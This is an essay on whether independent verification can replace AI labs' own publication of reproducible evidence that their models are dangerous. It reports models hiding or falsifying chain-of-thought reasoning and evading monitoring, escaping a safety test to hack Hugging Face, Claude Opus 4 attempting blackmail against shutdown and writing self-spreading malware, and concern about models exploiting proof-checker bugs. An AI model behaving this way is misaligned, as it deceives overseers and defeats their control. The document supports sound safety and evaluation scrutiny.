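# Can independent verification replace AI labs' own disclosure of reproducible evidence of danger?

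## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build and test AI models, use them in their own research, and sell access to some of them. Only the company's staff and the people it invites can examine a model that is not on sale. When employees or executives warn that such a model is dangerous, outsiders have little evidence besides the warning. The company could publish evidence that others can reproduce, or let an independent team examine its private evidence and report the findings. Whether the team's report can replace publication depends on what people are claiming about these models and what the evidence is for.

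The claims reached a wide public on 24 November 2026 through *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources who knew of the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in tests. Developers usually have a model write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, so that monitors can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

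Mills supported the story with events that readers could already look up. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other proofs. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models undergoing a safety test had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. These events are good evidence that unreleased models are capable and that some of them escaped a test. They have little bearing on concealed reasoning, for which readers have only the word of people Mills did not name. She did not identify the models, describe the tests or say how often the concealment occurred. Sources "familiar with the internal debates" may have run the tests or heard about them from a colleague. IBTimes UK, in *AI Staffers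 at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, noted that the article also had no response from executives to the charge that they would put profit before safety. Anonymity is understandable where employees may lack legal protection, but it prevents readers from weighing one source against another.

Both companies replied. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, probably referring to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI had published six days earlier. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of that document, OpenAI now asks for a "safety case" (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to proceed), with stronger evidence about the model's behaviour throughout training. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed the start of training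 for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills printed, neither company confirmed or denied that a model had concealed its reasoning. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), pointed out that neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI had released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week before the article appeared.

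OpenAI's published statements about its other models make the anonymous account easier to believe. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card (the safety document issued with a release), in which OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI also held back an intermediate version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and said it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. These statements point in the same direction as the Axios article, but they concern different models and OpenAI's wording is milder.

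People who know the industry disagree about how to take such warnings. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. He denied that the alarm was a marketing stunt and said that executives soften in public what they fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him under his own name. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with staff of both labs, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that internal safeguards had often been missing. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls such fears a distraction, according to *Frontier AI employees alarmed* (Tom's Hardware), although he also said that labs should close if their models prove unsafe. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests as devil's advocate that the warnings may be the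 next best way to slow the industry while governments decline to do so. Warnings made for that purpose could still be true, and knowing who is speaking and why helps a little in judging them, but it does not replace test results.

### Five kinds of claim

"The models are dangerous" combines several claims that need different evidence. The easiest to establish is that a model can do something once, because a single success is enough if someone can check it. The Riemann proof is an example. Exame reported that the communities around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, said they had formally verified it. Parekh wrote that mathematicians were still debating what the proof had and had not achieved. Even a sound proof does not show how much of the work the model did and how much the mathematician did.

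Claims about frequency need more evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were shutting it down. *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reports that the company described such misbehaviour as rare, hard to trigger, and more common than in earlier versions. To interpret "rare", a reader needs the number of trials, the number of episodes and the conditions. One episode in ten independent runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.3 and 45 per cent. The rate also depends on the set-up as much as on the model, since a test designed to provoke blackmail will produce more of it than ordinary office work.

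A claim about the speed of improvement requires the same measure at two or more dates. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. Lower scores are better. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to resolve open mathematical problems. These scores support a claim about speed only if the score meant the same thing throughout, and outsiders soon questioned whether it did.

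Mills also makes claims about causes. One of the article's headings is that models know they are being watched, which is one explanation of why their written reasoning misleads. But the written reasoning may also be a poor record of the computation that produced the answer, or training may have rewarded explanations that look tidy. A transcript of the misleading text is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by telling the model that nobody is monitoring it, or by comparing checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) from before and after the suspected cause.

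A claim that a danger is absent is the hardest to support. OpenAI made such a claim when it determined that GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up the building of better AI. If a dangerous behaviour appears in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and that figure covers only situations like the ones in the test. A model may also perform below its ability because the testers gave it poor tools or because it recognised the test. Results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute admitted that it was far from being able to say it had found the limit of a model's abilities. It also judged the science too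 young for outside tests to certify any system as safe.

The Axios article is strongest on individual incidents of model behavior and weakest on how often such behavior occurs and what causes it. A verifier asked to check the article's claims would first have to decide which ones to check.

### Disclosure, reproduction and verification

Self-disclosure means that a company publishes a finding about its own models, with whatever evidence it chooses to include. That evidence can be very limited, as in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which announced "preliminary evidence" that the company's coming Astra model might cross its most serious threshold for hacking ability. A system card with dozens of test results is also self-disclosure.

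Evidence is reproducible when it comes with enough detail and access for a competent outsider to repeat the test and compare results. Pachocki's disclosure was generous, since he published figures that he acknowledged help OpenAI's competitors, but the figures are not reproducible. OpenAI computed them on text from its internal codebase, so nobody outside can calculate the same score, even for a model that is on sale. Cost can also keep outsiders from repeating a test. Parekh described one research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) in about 36 hours. He estimated that a customer who exhausts a $200-a-month plan gets about 3 million in the same time. An outsider with the right prompt but a tenth of the tokens could honestly report that the behaviour did not appear.

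Independent verification is a check by people outside the company's control, who see the evidence or the model and report their own conclusion. It can take three forms. If a company reports that its model gave misleading explanations in 12 of 200 runs, a verifier could repeat the test with the same checkpoint, prompts, tools and grading rules. That would expose a fluke or a false report, but it would also repeat any flaw in the test's design. The verifier could instead use another method, such as new tasks and a different way of detecting misleading explanations. This can reveal a flawed design, but if the two results differ, it is unclear at first which is wrong. Finally, the verifier could review the company's evidence, reading the 200 transcripts to check whether those 12 explanations really are misleading and the other 188 are not. Review is often the only option after an incident, because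 nobody wants to repeat the incident, but reviewers can miss what the company never recorded or did not hand over.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but was writing for herself, doubts that verification is the right thing to ask for at present. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks outside teams should act less like auditors and more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them. Her objection has force against claims such as "difficult to control", but much less against a threshold decision or a count of episodes, which a second team can check.

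### Who the verifiers are

Few organisations have the skill and access to do this. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and complexity of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own, and investigates incidents at AI companies. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive people or covertly pursue their own goals. Redwood Research, also a Berkeley nonprofit, studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against the people in charge of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading companies' models before and after release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under agreements with their developers. Some verifiers are embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

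Apollo's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4 show how the categories overlap. Apollo found the model attempting to write self-spreading malware and leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself, and advised against deploying that version. It added that the attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic published these conclusions in its own safety report, then released a later version with more safeguards. The findings came from independent verification and were published through self-disclosure, but the public could not reproduce them because the released version was different from the one Apollo had tested.

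Short testing periods limit what verifiers can conclude. Some verifiers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. The AI Security Institute says a few days are enough for automated tests, which it considers low in accuracy, but its most rigorous work, in which experts probe the model by hand, can take several weeks.

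### What published evidence is for

Published evidence does four things for the world, and a verifier's report replaces it only so far as the report does them too.

Reproducible evidence gives people grounds for belief. Cotra's standard is that outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard questions. A report that includes data can meet that standard. For example, METR published a chart of Anthropic's internal and public models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used it to calculate that the internal models led by about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026, without relying on anyone's opinion about whether the gap was large. If METR had said only that it had looked and the concern was justified, it would have persuaded only people who already trusted it.

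Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes. Within days of Pachocki's post, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, as thezvi recounted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Others asked whether OpenAI had corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable. These critics may be wrong, but they did not need OpenAI to select them. A verifier's work needs the same scrutiny, and Cotra adds that companies could otherwise hire evaluators for their friendliness. METR, her employer, does not fully meet her ideal. Its report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods but not its prompts or code.

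Defenders also need knowledge they can use. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies have warned that time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks is running out. To prepare, a security team has to know what a model attacked and which defences held. Rival labs need enough detail to try a safety technique on their own systems, and Cotra finds that system cards and risk reports (companies' published arguments about how dangerous their models are) rarely provide it. A verdict without such details helps defenders least, however trustworthy its author, but the same details can also help an attacker.

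Finally, publication leaves a record that lasts after researchers resign, companies retire models and replace their test sets, and a verifier's access ends with its contract. OpenAI's score for GPT-3.5 became informative only years later, when there were better models to compare it with. If the company discards the private text behind that score, nobody will be able to recheck it or add comparable scores for newer models. The same will be true of a verifier's finding if the transcripts behind it stay on the company's servers.

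## What a lab would have to publish, and why it holds back

A company that wanted outsiders to repeat one of its danger tests would have to publish much more than a score. The fullest list of what they need is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored in a set way. After consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, McCaslin and colleagues arrived at 28 criteria, which the table condenses.

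| What to publish | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, with the safeguards active during the test | An outsider tests a different version, or gets refusals where the company got answers |
| The tasks, or one typical task with a sample answer | Readers cannot judge how hard the test is or how closely it resembles a real threat |
| Elicitation: prompts, tools, attempts allowed, limits on time and tokens | The same model scores lower in a weaker set-up |
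| The scoring rule, and the people or model that applied it | A switch from open answers to multiple choice can change the score |
| The number of tasks and of complete runs, with average and best scores | One lucky run passes for the model's usual ability |
| A measure of uncertainty, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval | Readers mistake noise for a difference between models |
| A human baseline: who took the test, with how much time and which tools | Nobody can tell whether 60 per cent is alarming |
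| The reasoning from score to risk, and the results that would have changed it | The company can explain away any score |

The model version matters because companies often test several. A version without safeguards gives an idea of what an attacker could get by defeating them, while the version on sale may refuse the same questions. A version with safeguards can also score higher than one without, as o1 did on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages performance.

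On the last item in the table, McCaslin and colleagues want companies to decide before a test which scores would be conclusive. A company that waits until it has seen the score can set the threshold wherever it likes. On an easy multiple-choice test, for example, a model that scores below science undergraduates almost certainly lacks an expert's laboratory skill, but a model that scores above them may lack it too, since choosing among listed answers is easier than rescuing a failed experiment.

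The standard covers only the reporting, so a report could meet all 28 criteria and still describe a bad test. Even with a full report, outsiders may not be able to repeat the result if the model or the questions remain private. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues would let the company show it to an independent body, which would confirm in the report that it had seen the detail. The standard therefore already relies on verification to fill gaps in what a company publishes.

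### What company reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard, which they had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available at the time. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Individual tests were covered even less fully. For any single test, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria. The companies had written these reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues think that reporting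 has become more detailed over time.

Some of the gaps could mislead a careful reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but a reader relying on OpenAI's report would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

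Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so briefly that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

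Even with better reporting, the size of the danger would have remained uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Models soon reach the top of such benchmarks, and it is unclear what a top score implies about a real attack. Finding out whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work requires observing people in the laboratory.

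### A dangerous subject without a recipe

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps untrained people do the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. In a Massachusetts laboratory, 153 beginners worked on a harmless stand-in, a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The staff who judged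 their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The team had also registered its main measure of success in advance, so it could not switch later to one that gave a more striking result.

That measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction in success) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

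The result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the headline figures. The team had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project. The models dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the second half of the trial. In its system card for Mythos 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement does not contradict the trial, which tested beginners. But a trial of beginners using 2025 models is poor evidence about what either beginners or well-resourced attackers could do with newer models.

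The trial was very well reported, though. Hong and colleagues published the task definitions, success criteria, model list, randomisation method and statistical plan. They also disclosed that they had lowered one success threshold after the study ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publication and approved it. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that helped fund the work, had one seat on the board. Another team could run the same trial with newer models, but it would probably need the companies' help to get versions without safety filters.

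### The fourfold productivity claim

Anthropic published much less about a subject that doesn't involve weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model available only to selected partners, Anthropic reported a survey in which its technical staff estimated how much more productive the model made them than they would be without AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was "on the order of 4×".

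Anthropic used the figure in a safety argument. It treats AI doubling the overall pace of AI progress as a serious threshold. It argued that a fourfold gain for individual employees still left the pace below double, because developing new ideas takes computing power for experiments as well as people. It added that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further to double the pace.

Redwood Research objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the public could not tell what the survey had measured. Redwood says "4×" might mean that staff are as useful with AI as they would be working four times as fast without it. It might mean that the company is as productive as if it had four times as many people, which is a much smaller gain because some work cannot be divided. Or it might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without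 AI, which could be true even if much of that work was hardly worth doing. Some people measure the share of the work that AI does, for instance by counting lines of code, but there is no simple way to convert that share into a speedup.

The choice decides whether the claim is alarming. Redwood's rough formula for research speed is L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is how fast staff work and C is their computing power for experiments, both as multiples of earlier levels. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall pace becomes ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75. That is close to Anthropic's threshold, but Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for L somewhat plausible. These give an overall pace of about 1.3 and 2.1, so the same survey answer can fall on either side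 of the threshold. With the central exponent of 0.55, staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace, whereas Anthropic's statement implies about forty times. The two organisations may disagree about how research works, or they may mean different things by productivity.

Redwood Research guesses that Mythos made staff about 1.55 times as fast. It proposes only that a lab publish its survey question, state how long people spent answering, and admit it if the survey was a quick one. METR has done at least this much. In a METR (2026) survey, people estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR published its reasons for thinking such estimates are too high, including that its own staff gave the lowest ones. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used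 5,305 records of AI-assisted work by seven employees. It estimated that AI cut the time those tasks took by a factor of between 1.5 and 13, which METR treats only as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain.

Anthropic had published the methods and caveats of an earlier study of its staff. It later released more about the Mythos survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, according to an edit to the LessWrong version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A comment there quotes the corresponding survey for Opus 4.6, in which 16 people reported gains from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 and a mean of 152. These figures let a reader see how far a few high answers can raise an average, and publishing them reveals nothing about how to build a model.

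### Which reasons justify silence

Companies cited danger as a reason to withhold a model well before today's systems. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions but held back the largest, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November.

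In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published a model the same size as GPT-2 before OpenAI had released its own in full. They had trained it with about $50,000 of computing, and it predicted most test texts about as well as OpenAI's. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy GPT-2, but his version was much weaker. Given that the other replication succeeded, his failure would have been a poor reason to doubt OpenAI. The successful replication confirmed what OpenAI had said about the model's ability and showed that withholding the model would keep it from others for only a few months. It could not establish whether the model was dangerous. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could equally mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the delay was useful.

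The risk of misuse is still the best reason to withhold details. A laboratory protocol, a working attack on software or a method of defeating safeguards can directly help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues accept redaction in such cases and give a sample question with the pathogen and laboratory steps blacked out but the format and difficulty still clear. The finding itself, such as that a model outscored virologists, gives an attacker little more than a reason to try. If the model has been released with weak safeguards, that could justify withholding the finding until the company fixes them. The risk of misuse is a weak reason to withhold findings about an unreleased model, which only insiders and thieves can use.

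A lab may fear that disclosing a finding alone will help rivals go faster. A rival that learns a method works does not have to find that out for itself, and news of a leap forward may lead it to hurry. Anthropic relied on this reason in the Mythos Preview card. It claimed that human researchers, without significant help from AI, had produced the model's jump in ability, and said this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave outside reviewers more detail. Anyone who thinks the race between companies is dangerous should accept that reason for withholding details of the research advance. But it does not justify withholding how a finished model behaves in a safety test, which is little help to anyone building another model. The reason is also weak when the company has already advertised the leap to customers.

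Trade secrets justify withholding less. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave out elicitation details because these are commercially valuable, and prompts and tools that get more out of a model can be part of the product. The number of runs, the confidence interval and the qualifications of the human experts have no such value. They are also quick to write down. When McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample reports, many of the criteria took only a few sentences.

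Labs have a sound reason not to publish a whole test. Once the questions circulate online, later models may learn the answers in training, and a high score then reflects memory. Publishing a single example carries little of that risk, and publishing scores carries none. In its report on a checkpoint that had not yet been released, SecureBio named its tests, their question formats and the reasoning setting it had used. Readers can use those details to compare scores without seeing the full set of questions.

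Labs may withhold information for two legal reasons. First, the law may restrict some technical information, which justifies leaving out a detail or even a whole comparison. In one of STREAM's sample reports, export rules made it impractical to recruit human experts for a baseline. Second, a company may fear that a published finding will be used in court as proof that it knew of a danger. That fear explains why lawyers advise silence, but it doesn't justify silence to the people at risk. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, during which many patients were exposed to heart risks.

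### How to interpret silence

Withholding evidence would matter little if outsiders could assume the worst of a silent company. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why buyers can sometimes do this with a seller. Their argument applies to a seller who knows a product's quality and has evidence that buyers can check. The seller can show this evidence or withhold it, but cannot forge it.

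Suppose five labs have run the same danger test, on which a higher score is worse, and scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Outsiders know the scores but not which lab got which, and every lab wants to look safe. If no lab publishes, outsiders assume each scored the average, 50. The labs with 10 and 30 would look safer than that if they published, so they do. The average of the remaining three is now 70, so the lab with 50 publishes too. That leaves 70 and 90, with an average of 80, so the lab with 70 publishes. Outsiders can then infer that the one lab still silent scored 90.

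The reasoning fails when publishing itself harms a lab. If that harm is as bad as looking 15 points more dangerous, the labs with scores of 10, 30 and 50 still publish. For the lab with 70, publishing is now as bad as a score of 85, while silence is only as bad as the 80 that outsiders assume. It stays silent, and outsiders can't distinguish it from the lab with 90. They also can't tell whether a lab is protecting a valuable trade secret or merely fears a lawsuit.

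It also breaks down when outsiders do not know whether a lab has any evidence to show. Suppose publication is free again, but there are five more labs that never ran the test and cannot prove that they have no results. Their models would have averaged 50. The labs with 10, 30 and 50 still publish, and the seven silent labs average (5 × 50 + 70 + 90) ÷ 7, or about 58.6. Outsiders judge each silent lab by that average, so the lab with 70 does better by staying silent, and the lab with 90 looks only slightly worse than average.

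In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that during those weeks it was unclear whether Google had tested the model at all. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released the same year.

An AI lab's silence is especially hard to interpret because the lab does not always want to look safe. It may want regulators to think its model is harmless and investors to think it is powerful. If its staff describe alarming behaviour and the lab publishes nothing, readers will suspect that the evidence is either damning or thin, depending on whether they expect companies to hide danger or exaggerate it.

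A verifier could remove some of this uncertainty without seeing any scores. If it confirmed which five of the ten labs had run the test, outsiders could ignore the other five. They would then assume a score of 80 for each of the two tested labs that had not published, and the lab that scored 70 would have a reason to publish.

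## Claims that can be checked without access to the model

Outsiders can check some claims about an unreleased model without using the model or trusting the lab, because the model has produced something they can test. A mathematical proof is the clearest case. It may take enormous effort to find, but anyone competent can then check it step by step, and its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Similarly, when a model produces a demonstration of a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can run the demonstration on their own copy. Outsiders can't check a transcript of a model misleading its developers in this way, because a person could have written it.

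Two labs offered evidence of this kind in autumn 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, released it as 17 million lines of Lean code.

### What Lean guarantees

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier steps, theorems already proved or axioms. An author can mark a step as missing or add an axiom that assumes what needs proving, so a checker also lists every unproved assumption the theorem depends on. If that list contains only Lean's three standard axioms and the kernel has no relevant bug, the statement follows from those axioms.

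The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its title suggests. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Nobody could prove that version, but other mistakes can make a hard theorem easy, and a proof of the easy version would pass every check.

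A person who knows both Lean and the mathematics therefore has to read the statement. This is simple when all the concepts are already in Mathlib, a library whose definitions experts have examined, but much harder when they aren't. Buzzard cites a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

### The Riemann proof

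Mathlib already contains a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two separate tools had confirmed that its final theorem was Mathlib's statement, and several kernels had accepted the proof.

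The communities used several kernels because any one of them might have a bug that lets a false proof through. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that a model might exploit one to avoid the work of a real proof. He had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. He had just built a kernel called con-leche, which Claude wrote under his close supervision. It comes with a mathematical proof that its method cannot accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Anthropic's model therefore helped to build one of the tools that checked Anthropic's proof, which would be a serious weakness if the verdict relied on con-leche alone. But other people had written kernels in different programming languages, and these reached the same result.

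Readers can also check the proof themselves, because Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the exported proof, his logs and the commands for repeating his checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the full comparison needs a computer with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, and that the fastest checker took under four minutes on a large machine. This evidence is fully reproducible, although the model that helped produce it remains private.

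On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof, at about 76,000 lines. It passed all the checks that Rubinstein completed the next day, including those by six kernels (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians still lack a complete human-readable account. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not evidence that anyone has found an error.

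### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's manuscripts are much less settled. In late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest are ordinary written arguments that experts have to read. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

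Even when a manuscript comes with Lean code, the code may not prove its main theorem. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counted around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. Although OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, it put the code next to the paper, and a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have thought that it did. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the whole collection, but he had no reason to think that they would fail.

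A similar mismatch affected OpenAI's best-known result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but the Lean check does not support the written proof that people have been trying to read.

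There are too few readers to check the unformalised manuscripts. Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. Publishing an argument lets others check it, but checking takes time, and hundreds of papers arrived at once.

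OpenAI handled a later result differently. In October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Outsiders could examine the proof themselves if it were public, but for now they have to wait for the physicists' judgement.

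### Flaws in software

A good report of a software flaw names the affected version of the program, the place in the code and an input that triggers the flaw, so the recipient can test the claim. The maintainer, the person or team responsible for the program, runs that input on an isolated copy. If the program crashes or does something it should never do, the flaw is real. The maintainer then judges whether an attacker could reach it, since many flaws are harmless in practice. After writing a fix, the maintainer runs the same input again to check that it no longer works. These steps are the same whether a person or a model found the flaw.

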